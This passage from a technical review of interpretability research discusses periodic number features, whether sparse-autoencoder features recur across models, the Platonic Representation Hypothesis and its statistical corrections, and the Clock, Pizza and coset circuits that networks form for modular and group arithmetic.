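Fu and colleagues then tested a stronger property, which is whether a linear classifier can read the remainder of *n* divided by *T* from the embedding. For *T* = 10, the remainder is simply the last digit. They corrected the classifier's accuracy for guessing:

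κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

For *T* = 10, an accuracy of 55% gives (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5, or 50%. A value of 0% means chance accuracy, and 100% means every answer is correct.

Several networks of about 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A transformer reached 96% for *T* = 2 and 85% for *T* = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, reached 95% and 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance for both, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

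### Why a spike isn't enough

Fu and colleagues prove that the two properties can come apart. Let Φ be the total squared size of F at period *T* and its harmonics (the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on). The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ is zero, no linear classifier can find the remainder better than chance.
2. For any *T*, Φ can be as large as we like while every linear classifier is as close to chance as we like.

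The first part holds because Φ measures how far apart the average embeddings for the different remainders are. If Φ is zero, the averages coincide. For the second part, they write each number as n = r + mT, where *r* is the remainder, and give it an embedding that is just one number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

With *T* = 2, A = 1 and B = 0, all even numbers are at 0 and all odd numbers are at 1, so a cut at 0.5 separates them perfectly. With B = 2, each number's embedding is the number itself, so even and odd numbers alternate along the line and no cut classifies more than 50.1% of them correctly. But the average embedding of the odd numbers is still 1 above that of the even numbers, so Φ is 250 in both cases.

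This construction is limited because, with B = 2, the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong as the one at period 2, so a graph wouldn't show a spike there. A visible spike also doesn't guarantee separation. For example, each embedding could be a random number with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.1 if *n* is even and minus 0.1 if it is odd. F adds up all 1,000 numbers, so the small difference accumulates and the spike is about ten times as high as its surroundings. The classifier uses only one number at a time, so it would be right only about 54% of the time.

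The LSTM's embeddings have the same problem. They vary so much among numbers with the same last digit that the differences between last digits are lost. The best ratio of variation between last digits to variation among numbers sharing a last digit was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

### What makes the representations converge

Fu and colleagues next changed one part of training at a time. To test the role of the data, they trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text:

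| Change to the training text | κ for *T* = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53% |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45% |
| Context of two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 29% |
| Each number drawn at random with its usual frequency | Chance |

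The spikes looked almost the same in all of these runs, which confirms that the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. For the remainders to be separable, the model must learn from how numbers occur together with words and with each other. Words seem to matter more, because separating the numbers from their original text had a greater effect than allowing only one number per sequence.

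The architecture and the optimizer also matter. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for turning a network's errors into changes to its weights. For *T* = 10, the transformer reached 85% with Muon and 72% with AdamW, and Gated DeltaNet reached 78% and 70%. Mamba-2 did better with AdamW, reaching 80% compared with 77% for Muon. The LSTM failed with both twelve layers and four, so its size doesn't seem to be the reason. It succeeded once the researchers added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, like the residual stream in a transformer.

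These differences are between fairly small models trained on little text. Existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters came close to 100% for periods of 2, 5 and 10. So the stronger kind of convergence is also widespread, but it isn't automatic. Separable remainders seem to be useful, since the model trained on unaltered text learned addition faster afterwards than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders, because the random numbers would also have kept the second model from learning other things about numbers.

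The role of the tokenizer is clearest in models trained only on addition. If each token holds up to three digits, then in 2,600 + 3,700 the first number becomes the tokens 2 and 600, and the second becomes 3 and 700. To get the last token of the answer, the model has to add 600 and 700 and keep the remainder after dividing by 1,000, which is 300. Training on such sums with up to nine digits produced the periods 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000, with nearly perfect separation for both optimizers.

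When every number and sum fits into one token, nothing wraps around. Models trained on these shorter sums did not converge, and the usual spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 no longer appeared reliably. With Muon, the spikes were at unrelated periods. With AdamW, the model from one seed eventually learned to add numbers it hadn't seen in training, and the model from the other never did. Fu and colleagues used only two seeds for each optimizer, so we don't know how often either outcome occurs.

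The periods also depend on the base. Models that learned addition in base 15 had separable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes were at arbitrary periods and the remainders weren't separable. Fu and colleagues argue that this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, so the model can't split the task into independent smaller ones.

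## Do the relations among features recur across networks?

The relations among features recur to some extent. Where two related language models have matching features, the features are arranged much more similarly than chance would predict, although the exact distances between them match far less well. This evidence covers a minority of the features and only closely related models. Researchers have compared the arrangement of *inputs* in a wider range of networks. More capable networks are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but two networks can be alike in this way and still have different features.

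### Similar spaces with different features

Lan and colleagues' hypothesis of Analogous Feature Universality states that SAEs on different models may learn different features, but the spaces these features span are similar after a rotation or a comparable change of axes. For example, the features for joy, grief and rage could point in completely different directions in two models, yet joy could be closer to grief than to rage in both. Lan and colleagues consider this a weak form of universality, and they don't claim that models approach a single true set of features.

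To test the hypothesis, they matched and filtered latents as described earlier, kept only one-to-one pairs with a correlation of at least 0.1, and compared the SVCCA and RSA scores with those of shuffled pairings. Three of their comparisons between single layers came out as follows:

| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
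| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | not given |

In both Gemma comparisons, random pairings scored below 0.01 on SVCCA and below 0.001 on RSA, so the matched features are clearly arranged more similarly than by chance. The first comparison is the least informative, because the instruction-tuned model started from the other model's weights and didn't learn its features independently.

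Lan and colleagues also compared every layer of Pythia-70m with every layer of Pythia-160m. Apart from the first layers, nearly all pairs of layers had p-values of at most 0.01. The middle layers of the small model were most similar to the middle layers of the large one, and its last layer was most similar to the large model's later layers. Neither measure uses a layer's position, so this ordering is a good sign that the similarity is real. The first layer of either model was not significantly similar to any layer of the other, but in the image networks that Li and colleagues compared, the first layers agreed the most. Lan and colleagues suggest that the first layers of language models may contain few meaningful features to compare.

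RSA scores are much lower than SVCCA scores throughout. RSA compares distances, so it tests groups that we define by geometry more directly, and its score of 0.20 is weak. But this score may understate the agreement. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular directions of length 1 are always √2 apart. Ranking thousands of almost equal distances produces mostly noise, even if the two models agree on the few features that are close together.

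### Emotions, countries and months

The hypothesis also applies to smaller groups. Lan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for lists of words on a topic, removed ambiguous words by hand, and assigned a feature to the topic if one of its five most activating tokens was on the list. The table shows the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

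| Topic | Features (Pythia) | SVCCA (Pythia) | RSA (Pythia) | Features (Gemma) | SVCCA (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 |

Shuffled pairings averaged between 0.05 and 0.17 on SVCCA and about zero on RSA. All the Pythia scores were significant. Lan and colleagues report an RSA score of 0.76 for the names of the months in the Pythia models, the highest of any topic. This fits the circles of months that Engels and colleagues found in other models.

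We can't conclude from the table that some topics are more universal than others, because their ranking depends on the measure and the models. Countries rank second in Pythia by SVCCA but near the bottom by RSA, and people and roles rank last in Pythia but first in Gemma.

The scores for emotions may also depend partly on having several features for the same word. Of the 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m, four respond to "free", four to "pain" and three to "smile". If the four "free" features are close together in both models, this raises the similarity score even if the models relate joy to grief differently. The 32 features for the names of 12 months must include duplicates too. Lan and colleagues didn't find any word greatly over-represented, but a comparison with one feature per word would show whether duplicates affect the scores.

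Every topic also scored higher than random sets of features of the same size. This test is fairly easy to pass, since random sets needn't contain features that match each other. A harder test would use the same number of well-matched features with no topic in common. Lan and colleagues propose something similar for future work. Until someone runs such a test, we know that matched features about emotions are arranged similarly in both models, but not that the shared topic is the reason.

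### How much the filters raise the scores

The clearest measurement comes from two SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. The SVCCA score was 0.73 without filtering and rose to 0.94 when they removed the features that respond most strongly to full stops and padding. When they instead removed the features for seven randomly chosen tokens, and repeated this ten times, the score stayed at 0.73. So the increase comes from removing features that the matching method handles badly, not simply from having fewer features.

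The filters don't make the argument circular, because none of them uses the decoder directions. They also can't explain why correct pairings score higher than shuffled ones, since both use the same filtered features. But the scores cover only the features that remain after filtering, which were 4,796 of 32,768 (15%) in the comparison of Pythia layers 3 and 5. The rest might have no counterpart, or might have one that the method can't identify.

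The quality of the SAEs also affects the scores. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70m, using only about 1% as much text as the published SAEs. The average SVCCA score between two SAEs for the same layer was only 0.38, even though both came from the same model, and very few pairs survived the filters. A score this low between SAEs from two different models would therefore not be evidence that the models differ.

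### The control with a randomized model

SAEs can find interpretable latents even in a model with random weights, so two models could appear similar only because they processed the same text. To test this, Lan and colleagues replaced all of Pythia-70m's weights except the token embeddings with random ones, trained SAEs on the result, and compared them with SAEs trained on the original model. Both scores were very low, even between corresponding layers, and only 1% of the pairs remained after filtering.

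The control suggests that text and an SAE aren't enough to produce the similarity. This evidence is limited, though, because the SAEs for both models were of the weaker kind. When Lan and colleagues compared the SAEs for the original model with the published SAEs for the same model, some layers also showed almost no similarity. A more direct control would compare two models with different random weights, since the question is whether untrained models can resemble each other.

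Even with a perfect control of this kind, trained models could have similar feature spaces because they have learned which words occur in similar contexts. That would be real convergence, but it wouldn't show that the models use what they have learned in similar ways.

### What a match says about computation

The arrangement of features affects what later layers can do. If the directions for "joy" and "smile" have a cosine of 0.5, a neuron that reads the joy direction also receives an input of 0.5 whenever "smile" is active with strength 1. If two models have the same arrangement, their later layers can use or correct for the same overlaps.

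But SVCCA and RSA ignore the weights that follow, which determine which of these happens. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, both have a circle of weekdays, but only Mistral does weekday arithmetic much better than guessing. The relation among features can therefore recur without the computation that uses it. Matching feature spaces are evidence for shared within-layer groups, but only a starting point for finding shared circuits.

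### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued more broadly that as networks become more capable, the distances between inputs in their representations become more similar, even if one network processes images and the other text. They suggested that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named the "platonic representation" after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

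To compare a vision model with a language model, the experiment uses captioned photographs, giving the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each photograph, it finds the nearest neighbours in the vision model and checks whether their captions are also neighbours of the original photograph's caption in the language model. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. They averaged the language model's activations over all tokens of a caption, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. Like Huh and colleagues, they found that better language models agreed more with the vision models.

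Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- A network that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from than a network that solves one. Training on more tasks should therefore push networks towards the same solution.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it, because they can represent more functions.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size. Many complicated solutions can fit the same data, but there are fewer simple ones.

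The experiment doesn't separate these causes, since more capable language models usually have both more weights and more training text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations among the universal phenomena that a future theory of deep learning would have to explain.

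*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer models still agree more as they become more capable, provided the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between a vision model and a language model remains well below agreement between two models of the same kind, so even if the two kinds are approaching the same representation, they are still far from it.

### Larger networks look more similar than they are

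Gröger and colleagues showed that two properties of large networks raise similarity scores without any real increase in similarity. The first is width, which raises the CKA score even of layers that contain only noise. It also inflates the score of layers that share some signal. In one of their proofs, two such layers can have a true CKA of 0.25, but their measured score approaches 1 as they get wider while the number of inputs stays the same.

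The second is depth. Researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the best match, so deeper networks offer more chances for a high score by luck. Suppose two unrelated layers have a 1% chance of exceeding some score. Two networks with five layers each have 25 pairs, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is 22% if the pairs are independent. With 30 layers each, there are 900 pairs and it is almost certain. Neighbouring layers aren't independent in practice, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

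To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order for all its layers, and again record the best match. After many shuffles they take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large networks scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.37. Both corrected scores are about 0.13, so the apparent increase disappears.

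For each measure, they then calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with its own correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (10 neighbours) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (100 neighbours) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

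After the correction, the trend in CKA largely disappears, while agreement on nearest neighbours is almost unaffected. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. They found the same pattern for video and text. The correction shows that the evidence for global arrangements becoming more similar is weak. It doesn't show that they are unrelated, because all 204 combinations remained significantly similar even by CKA.

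This leaves much of the original evidence intact, since Huh and colleagues relied mainly on nearest neighbours, but their conclusion was about the whole representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between a very demanding claim and evidence based on a much less demanding criterion.

They also show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, which leaves global convergence an open question. Such a correction can hide a real similarity. Suppose two layers have a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.33. If some other combination of layers reaches 0.38 by chance, the threshold for the maximum is at least 0.38, and the corrected score falls to 0.03 or less, even though the similarity between the first two layers hasn't changed.

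### Shared neighbours, different distances

Unlike CKA, nearest neighbours are local and record only *which* inputs are close, not how close they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that either difference could explain why one trend survives and the other doesn't, so they looked for a global measure that also ignores distances.

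Their measure starts by linking the two closest inputs. It then keeps adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups, until all the inputs are in one tree. A tree of *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two networks have in common. If three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one network and at 0, 1 and 30 in another, both trees link the first input to the second and the second to the third. The score is therefore 1, although the distance between the second and third inputs is 2 in one network and 29 in the other.

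Using the same 204 combinations and correction, You and colleagues found that agreement on the tree also generally increases with capability. The tree and nearest-neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.97.

They then required the distances to agree as well. Each shared link now counts with a weight of

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ is now a tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and almost nothing with τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained:

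| Tolerance τ | Nearest neighbours | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

A stricter rule can only lower the score, so some decline is inevitable. More importantly, the score also rose less with capability as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They obtained similar results with a different definition of distance, and with video and text.

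The local half of this conclusion is stronger than the global half. The tree always includes the shortest link from each input, so every input is linked to its nearest neighbour. A link can be the shortest for at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in a tree of 1,024 inputs join nearest neighbours. The tree is therefore partly a local measure, and some correlation with the nearest-neighbour score is built in. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure and that others may behave differently.

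### Why agreement about inputs isn't agreement about features

Two networks can group the same inputs together using different features. A vision model might place photographs of dogs near each other because it has features for fur and snouts, and a language model might place the captions near each other because it has features for "leash" and "barking". The photographs and captions would then have matching nearest neighbours even if the models had no feature in common.

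Even identical distances between points wouldn't show that two networks have the same features, because different dictionaries can describe exactly the same points, as the two SAEs for the colour layer did.

The reverse can happen as well. Suppose two networks have the same two features, and three inputs activate them as follows:

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
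| R | 1 | 1 |

If one network represents feature 1 twice as strongly, R is 1 away from P and 2 away from Q, so its nearest neighbour is P. If the other network represents feature 2 twice as strongly, R's nearest neighbour there is Q. The distances and nearest neighbours differ between the networks even though the features are the same. The weak convergence of distances that You and colleagues found is therefore not evidence against shared features.

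Averaging over a caption hides further differences. A feature active on one token of a 20-token caption contributes only a twentieth of its strength to the average, and the average doesn't show which token activated it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that, without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, a high alignment score could reflect a spurious correlation. A better version of the Platonic hypothesis may therefore have to account for how networks use their representations in a task.

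## Do networks trained on modular addition form the same circuit?

Networks trained on modular addition form closely related but not identical circuits. The most closely analysed networks place numbers on circles, use a handful of frequencies, and have a separate group of neurons for each frequency. Which frequencies a network uses depends on the seed, and how many neurons take part depends on the training method. In 2023 researchers claimed that some of these networks add angles while others add vectors. Two papers from 2025 dispute this, and they are right about the first hidden layer, where the networks said to add angles mostly add vectors too. The papers also claim that all the networks use one algorithm, but whether this is true depends partly on how abstractly we describe an algorithm.

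### One group of neurons for each frequency

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *n* − 1, and must give the highest score to *c*, the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by the modulus *n*. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 when *n* = 12. There are only *n*² possible input pairs (3,481 for *n* = 59), so researchers can test a network on all of them.

A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum it computes before the ReLU. In most of these networks, the preactivations in the first hidden layer are close to

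N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φL) + cos(2πfb/n + φR)

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this a simple neuron. The frequency *f* is the number of full cycles each wave completes as *a* or *b* runs through all *n* numbers. The phases φL and φR shift the two waves.

To find a neuron's frequency, they write its preactivations for all pairs into an *n*-by-*n* table and apply a Fourier transform. For waves in the direction of *a*, the strength of frequency *k* is

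F(k) = |Σ N(a, b) exp(−2πika/n)|

where the sum runs over all pairs. For a simple neuron with *n* = 12 and *f* = 1, F(1) is 72, and F(k) is zero for every other *k* from 0 to 6. The neurons that share the same strongest frequency form a frequency cluster. In narrow layers, many neurons also have a weaker second frequency, but this becomes less common as the layer gets wider.

Clusters with different frequencies look different only because of the order in which we list the numbers. Suppose *n* = 59 and *f* = 12. Since 12 × 5 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59, listing the numbers in steps of five (0, 5, 10, 15 and so on) turns the neuron's twelve waves into a single smooth wave. This reordering also preserves addition, because every correct sum stays correct when we multiply *a*, *b* and *c* by 5. A network with frequency 12 is therefore equivalent to a network with frequency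 1 and relabelled numbers.

The clusters among Llama's 28 addition neurons behave similarly. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the six neurons with a period of 5 jointly write a vector whose angle roughly matches the sum modulo 5.

### Adding angles or adding vectors

Neel Nanda and colleagues were the first to work out how such a network adds. They studied a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and concluded that it adds angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza.

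Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. With *n* = 12 and *f* = 1, the number *a* is at an angle of 30*a* degrees, so 0 is at (1, 0), 3 is at (0, 1) and 6 is at (−1, 0). The Clock then adds the two angles with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention can do because it multiplies contents by proportions that themselves depend on the input. The Pizza only adds the two points as vectors. Three pairs that sum to 6 show the difference:

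| Pair | Clock | Pizza | Length of the Pizza vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 5) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 6) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The Clock maps all three pairs to the same point, the position of 6. The Pizza vectors all lie on the vertical line through the centre. The vector for (9, 9), which also sums to 6, is on the same line, at (0, −2). Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices like those of a pizza.

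The network therefore has to find the line and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Zhong and colleagues give an example of how it could do so. If (x, y) is the sum of the two vectors, it computes

p = (|x| − |y|) / 2

q = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / (2√2)

This works because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, so the step roughly doubles the angle. It turns (0, 2) into (−1, 0), the position of 6, and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0). A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks use a version with more terms.

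In the last step, both algorithms compare the result with the position of each possible answer. With w = 2πf/n, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

### Why one Pizza frequency isn't enough

The extra factor in the Pizza's score depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. For (3, 3) the factor is 1, so the correct answer 6 gets a score of 1 and the neighbouring answer 5 gets 0.87. For (1, 5), the two scores are only 0.5 and 0.43. Every answer gets 0 for (0, 6), (1, 7), (3, 9) and all other pairs of opposite numbers. Their sums differ, so no later step can recover the answer from this frequency alone.

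If *n* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With *n* = 59 and *f* = 1, the factor for two numbers that differ by 29 is only 0.03. At *f* = 2, it is almost 1. Using several frequencies therefore protects the network, because different pairs are weak at different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues tested this in a network that had learned the Pizza for *n* = 59. Its accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle of the embeddings and 91.4% when they kept three. A network that seemed to use the Clock reached 100% with three circles.

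The Pizza network also had three "accompanying" circles with twice the frequency of the first three. In the example with *n* = 12, a circle of frequency 2 puts 0 and 6 at the same point, (1, 0), and puts 3 and 9 at (−1, 0). If (x, y) is now the midpoint of the two numbers on this circle, the accompanying Pizza gives each answer the score

−(x cos(30c°) + y sin(30c°))

This score is correctly highest at *c* = 6 for (0, 6) and at *c* = 0 for (3, 9), but for (3, 3) it is wrongly highest at *c* = 0. If we add it to the main Pizza's score at half strength, the combined score is highest at the correct *c* for every pair. With all six circles, the trained network was also correct on every pair.

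### The evidence for two circuits

Zhong and colleagues compared transformers with learned attention to transformers whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. One of the two measures they used to tell the algorithms apart, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the effect of changing the embedding of *a* and the effect of changing the embedding of *b*. In a pure Pizza network, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two effects are the same and the cosine is 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing the embedding of *a* depends on the embedding of *b*.

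The other measure, distance irrelevance, looks at the scores of the correct answers:

(average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread means standard deviation. In a pure Pizza network with one frequency, the correct answer's score depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. Two typical networks gave these results:

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
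|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Across networks trained with different mixtures of constant and learned attention, scores changed fairly abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like as the share of learned attention increased. In wider networks, the change required a larger share of learned attention, probably because width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention. Some networks had intermediate scores and may have used the Pizza for some circles and the Clock for others.

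These results apply only to networks whose embeddings form circles. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other embeddings included lines and three-dimensional curves, which they left for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Even if the Clock and the Pizza turn out to be the same algorithm, we can't assume that networks without circular embeddings use it too.

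### From rotations to other groups

The Clock has a natural generalisation, which Chughtai and colleagues call group composition via representations. Here a representation is a rule that assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined element.
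3. Score each answer *c* by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The trace is highest when *c* = *ab*.

For addition modulo 12, ρ(a) can be a rotation by 30*a* degrees. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the trace is 2 cos(30(a + b − c)°), which is twice the Clock's score. A frequency is one choice of representation, and a frequency cluster is the set of neurons for that representation.

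Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at a network that combines two reorderings, *a* and *b*, of five objects. Its 128 neurons divided cleanly into groups. Seven handled the "sign" representation, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another 119 handled the "standard" representation, which uses 4-by-4 matrices, and two were always off. The matrix product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance in the 119 standard neurons, but removing it raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on *a* alone or *b* alone made no difference.

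The evidence for weak universality comes from seven mathematical groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. In another 50 runs on reorderings of five objects, the networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied between runs. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

### Coset circuits

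Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiments on reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that track cosets, and no evidence that the networks multiply matrices other than the trivial 1-by-1 matrices of the sign.

If five cards are shuffled twice, one neuron might detect whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. The first shuffle moves this card to some position *k*, and the second moves whichever card is in some position *m* to position 5, so the first card ends there only if *k* = *m*. All the shuffles that move position 1 to position *k* form a coset, and so do all those that move position *m* to position 5.

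The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It adds the value of *m*, subtracts the value of *k*, and applies a ReLU. If the two values match, the result is 0. Of the 20 mismatches, ten give a positive number and ten give a negative number. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0 as well, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs to detect those mismatches. If neither neuron is active, the card has reached position 5. Repeating this for all 25 combinations of a starting and a final position identifies the combined shuffle.

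Under this explanation, the two neurons together compute an absolute value, so replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should improve the network. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 trained networks, accuracy rose from 99.99% to 100% and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of both embeddings left accuracy at 100%, because matching values still cancel, but reversing only one reduced it to zero. Removing the neurons that didn't follow any coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

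Both explanations fit much of the evidence. A network that checks final positions in effect counts how many cards *ab* and *c* put in the same place. The trace of the standard representation is this count minus one, so scores that follow the trace don't show that the network multiplied matrices. Only the coset explanation predicts the improvement with absolute values.

The choice of explanation affects how many circuits we count. For one subgroup, the coset neurons matched one representation in some runs and a different one in others. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm would treat these as two circuits, but according to Stander and colleagues they behave identically. Some of the variation that Chughtai and colleagues reported could therefore come from describing the networks in terms of representations, but not all of it, since the networks can also learn cosets of different subgroups.

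Cosets alone can't explain modular addition in general. If *n* is prime, such as 59, the only subgroups are 0 by itself and the whole group, so no useful cosets exist.

### Approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues extend the idea to prime numbers. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split an addition into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor.

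For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, we can add 45 and 56 modulo 91 using their remainders modulo 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the remainders are 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Modulo 13, they are 6 and 4, which sum to 10. The numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17, 24 and so on) form one coset, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88) form another. The only number in both is 10, which is the answer, because 45 + 56 = 101 = 91 + 10.

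When *n* = 91, a neuron with frequency *f* = 13 can be part of this method because its wave repeats every 91/13 = 7 numbers, so its response depends only on the remainder after division by 7. With *n* = 59 and *f* = 12, the wave repeats every 4.92 numbers. This is slightly less than 5, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 5 and 10, with values of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. As the steps of 5 continue, the response gradually declines and becomes negative at 75, which is 16 modulo 59. The neuron therefore separates 16 from 0, even though 16 is only one away from a multiple of 5. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers spaced this way an approximate coset.

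With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and a number five places away scores 0.99. If we add the scores for frequency 17, the correct answer's total is 2 and the other number's is 0.06. The highest-scoring wrong answer is now ten places away, with a total of 1.71. Each further frequency tends to lower the wrong answers relative to the correct one. This sum of graded scores takes the place of the intersection of exact sets in the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

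McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Simple neurons fitted the first layer well in all of these networks. The MLPs still had perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced every neuron with fitted waves in *a* and *b*. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

For *n* = 66, which has exact cosets, the networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus. But they often learned only one such frequency along with others that don't, so they weren't carrying out the exact theorem.

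### How many frequencies does a network need?

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies are enough. They assume that a network picks *m* frequencies at random and gives each answer *k* the score

h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n)

The correct answer's score is *m*, since every cosine is 1. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats all the others by more than δ*m* if

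m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 59, a margin of δ = 0.1 and a probability of ρ = 0.9, this gives

m > (8.16 + 3.22) / (3.45 − 1) ≈ 4.6

so five frequencies are enough. The correct answer then has a score of 5, and all the others are below 4.5. The required number grows very slowly. For a modulus of 5,900, a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough.

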